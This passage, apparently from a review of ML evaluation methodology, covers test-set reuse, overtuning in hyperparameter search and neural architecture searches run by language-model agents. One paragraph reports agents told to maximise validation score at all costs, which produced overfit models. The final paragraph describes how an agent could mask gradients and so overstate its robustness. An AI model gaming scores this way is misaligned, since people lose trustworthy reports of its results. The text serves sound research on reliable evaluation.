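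A fresh test set removes the excess. Its images had no influence on the choice, so the winner's score on them equals its true accuracy on average, though the standard error of 0.5 points remains. Published evidence suggests that reusing the same images has a limited effect on evaluations of image classifiers. Recht and colleagues found nearly the same ranking of models on their new test sets. Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point for a ResNet-18 with 1,000 held-back images and got a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% when choosing it on the test set itself. Successive versions of one network make very similar mistakes, so chance differences between them could lower the error only slightly.

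Testing on new images doesn't remove the effect of luck in training. A network may do well because of its random starting weights, and it will then also do well on new images. That is fine for someone who deploys those exact weights, but a claim about the architecture requires training it again from several new sets of random starting weights.

### Overtuning

An inflated score is harmless to the user if the chosen network is still the best one. In the example with 300 equal networks, the winner's score is 1.4 points too high, but any other choice would have been just as good. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, study the case in which the user does lose something. Let $\lambda_t^*$ be the configuration with the lowest validation error after $t$ trials. Its overtuning is

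$$\text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \min_{t' \le t} \text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*),$$

the amount by which its true error exceeds that of the best configuration that ever held the lead. Dividing by the largest improvement over the first configuration gives relative overtuning. If successive leaders have true errors of 20, 16 and 17%, tuning gained four points and then lost one, so relative overtuning is 0.25. If the last leader had an error of 21%, it would be 1.25, and the user would have done better not to tune at all.

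Schneider and colleagues computed this ratio for seven public collections of tuning runs, most of them on tabular data. They left out the roughly 38% of runs in which tuning hardly improved on the first configuration, because the ratio is unstable for those runs. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning, and in another 10% it erased less than a tenth of the improvement. In about 10%, it erased all of the improvement or more.

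One collection showed almost no overtuning, whereas in two others it affected more than half of the runs and was severe in over 15%. A closer analysis of 14,400 runs on small datasets, each with 500 configurations, explains some of this variation. Having 5,000 examples instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of overtuning. Repeated cross-validation, which averages the validation error over many splits of the data, lowered the odds by almost 40% compared with a single split. Longer tuning raised the odds, though the effect levelled off. Flexible models were affected more than simple ones.

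Image datasets are much larger, so overtuning should be milder for most of the searches described so far. It is a greater concern for tabular data, or for a search that can attack only a few hundred images. The obvious remedy is to make the final choice on a separate set of examples, but that leaves less data for tuning. Schneider and colleagues cite a study of 118 datasets in which the chosen models were worse as a result.

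### Searches run by language-model agents

Language models can now run the whole process of writing the code for a network, training it and using its score to choose what to try next. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, July 2026) uses a language model to design a starting network and define a search space around it, which an evolutionary search then explores. The two stages test up to 320 candidates. The method beat the best published results on 11 of the 17 tasks tried, which included images, sound and medical signals.

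None of the main experiments measures robustness to changed inputs, whether from attacks, image corruption or deliberate shifts. A section headed "Robustness" examines whether the method still works with other random seeds, search algorithms and language models. This is robustness of the search procedure, as in RobustDARTS.

Jeong and colleagues separated the effect of architecture from that of training, a check that robustness papers could copy. They took the first network that the language model proposed and let the model tune only that network's training settings for 160 trials. On CIFARTile, a task built from tiled CIFAR-10 images, this lowered the error from 69.6% to 57.2%. With the same number of trials, searching over architecture and settings together lowered it to 11.2%. Architecture mattered more than training settings on five of the six tasks they checked. This contrasts with the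 results for adversarial training, but the starting networks here were sometimes very poor, whereas DenseNet-121 and WideResNet are strong designs.

The exception was a task called Language. The network with only its settings tuned had a test error of 0.27%, against 0.85% after the full search, even though the search lowered validation error from about 10% to 6%. Over ten repetitions, the evolutionary stage lowered median validation error from 7.5% to 6.9%, while median test error rose from 1.2% to 1.8%. Validation errors several times as high as test errors suggest that the validation and test data differ, so luck in selection may not be the only reason test error rose.

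Single runs can mislead too. In the main results, which use one random seed, the error on a task with spherical images was 38.7%. The average over ten seeds was 45.2%, which reduces the lead over the best published baseline from nearly ten points to three.

Other groups have measured the gap between validation and test scores more directly. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes agents from Meta that compete in past data-science competitions. It cites a 2025 experiment with an earlier agent, in which the share of runs that won a medal rose by 9 to 13 percentage points when the final entry was chosen by its test score instead of its validation score. Part of that gain is probably luck, because choosing by test score favors entries that happened to do well on the test set. The gain is therefore an upper estimate of how much bad selection lowers the medal rate.

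Hambardzumyan and colleagues address this by splitting the labelled data once, into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for the final choice. A separate program computes all the scores, and the agents never see the labels of the two 10% parts. With this setup, results kept improving between 24 and 72 hours of search. The researchers conclude that the decline seen in earlier work came from noisy evaluation, such as bugs and changing data splits, rather than from agents memorising the validation data.

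*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that only see scores. A fresh agent received the training data and a summary of the original agent's best strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or parts of words), but no validation data. It largely reproduced the original performance on eight tasks. A summary that short holds too little information for the strategy to depend much on quirks of individual validation examples.

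They also ran searches in which the agent learned only whether each new model beat the previous best. This worked as well as showing the exact scores, and it allows a guarantee. If the agent may submit $T$ models, the $j$-th improvement can occur in at most $N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$ different patterns of answers. With $n$ validation examples, the validation score of that model is then, with high probability, within

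$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}$$

of its true accuracy, where $\delta_j$ is the accepted chance of error for that step. For 50 submissions, 5,000 examples and a total error chance of 5% spread over seven improvements, the margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. These are worst-case limits, and actual errors should usually be smaller.

Bertran and colleagues got agents to overfit by giving them access to the validation data and telling them to maximise the validation score at all costs. Of 102 models, 38 scored over 10% better on validation than on held-back data. These gains disappeared when a fresh agent tried to reproduce them from a short message.

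None of these experiments used attacked images. When a search selects for resistance to attack, a weak attack can overstate robustness by far more than luck with the test images, whose effect grows slowly with the number of candidates. PGD did this with ABanditNAS, and fresh images wouldn't have revealed it because PGD would have failed on them too. An agent that writes its own code can also use operations outside the fixed list in a normal search space. For example, it might round the values inside the network, which would mask the gradient. So the final test of an agent's network should use attacks that the search didn't use, including at least one that doesn't rely on gradients.
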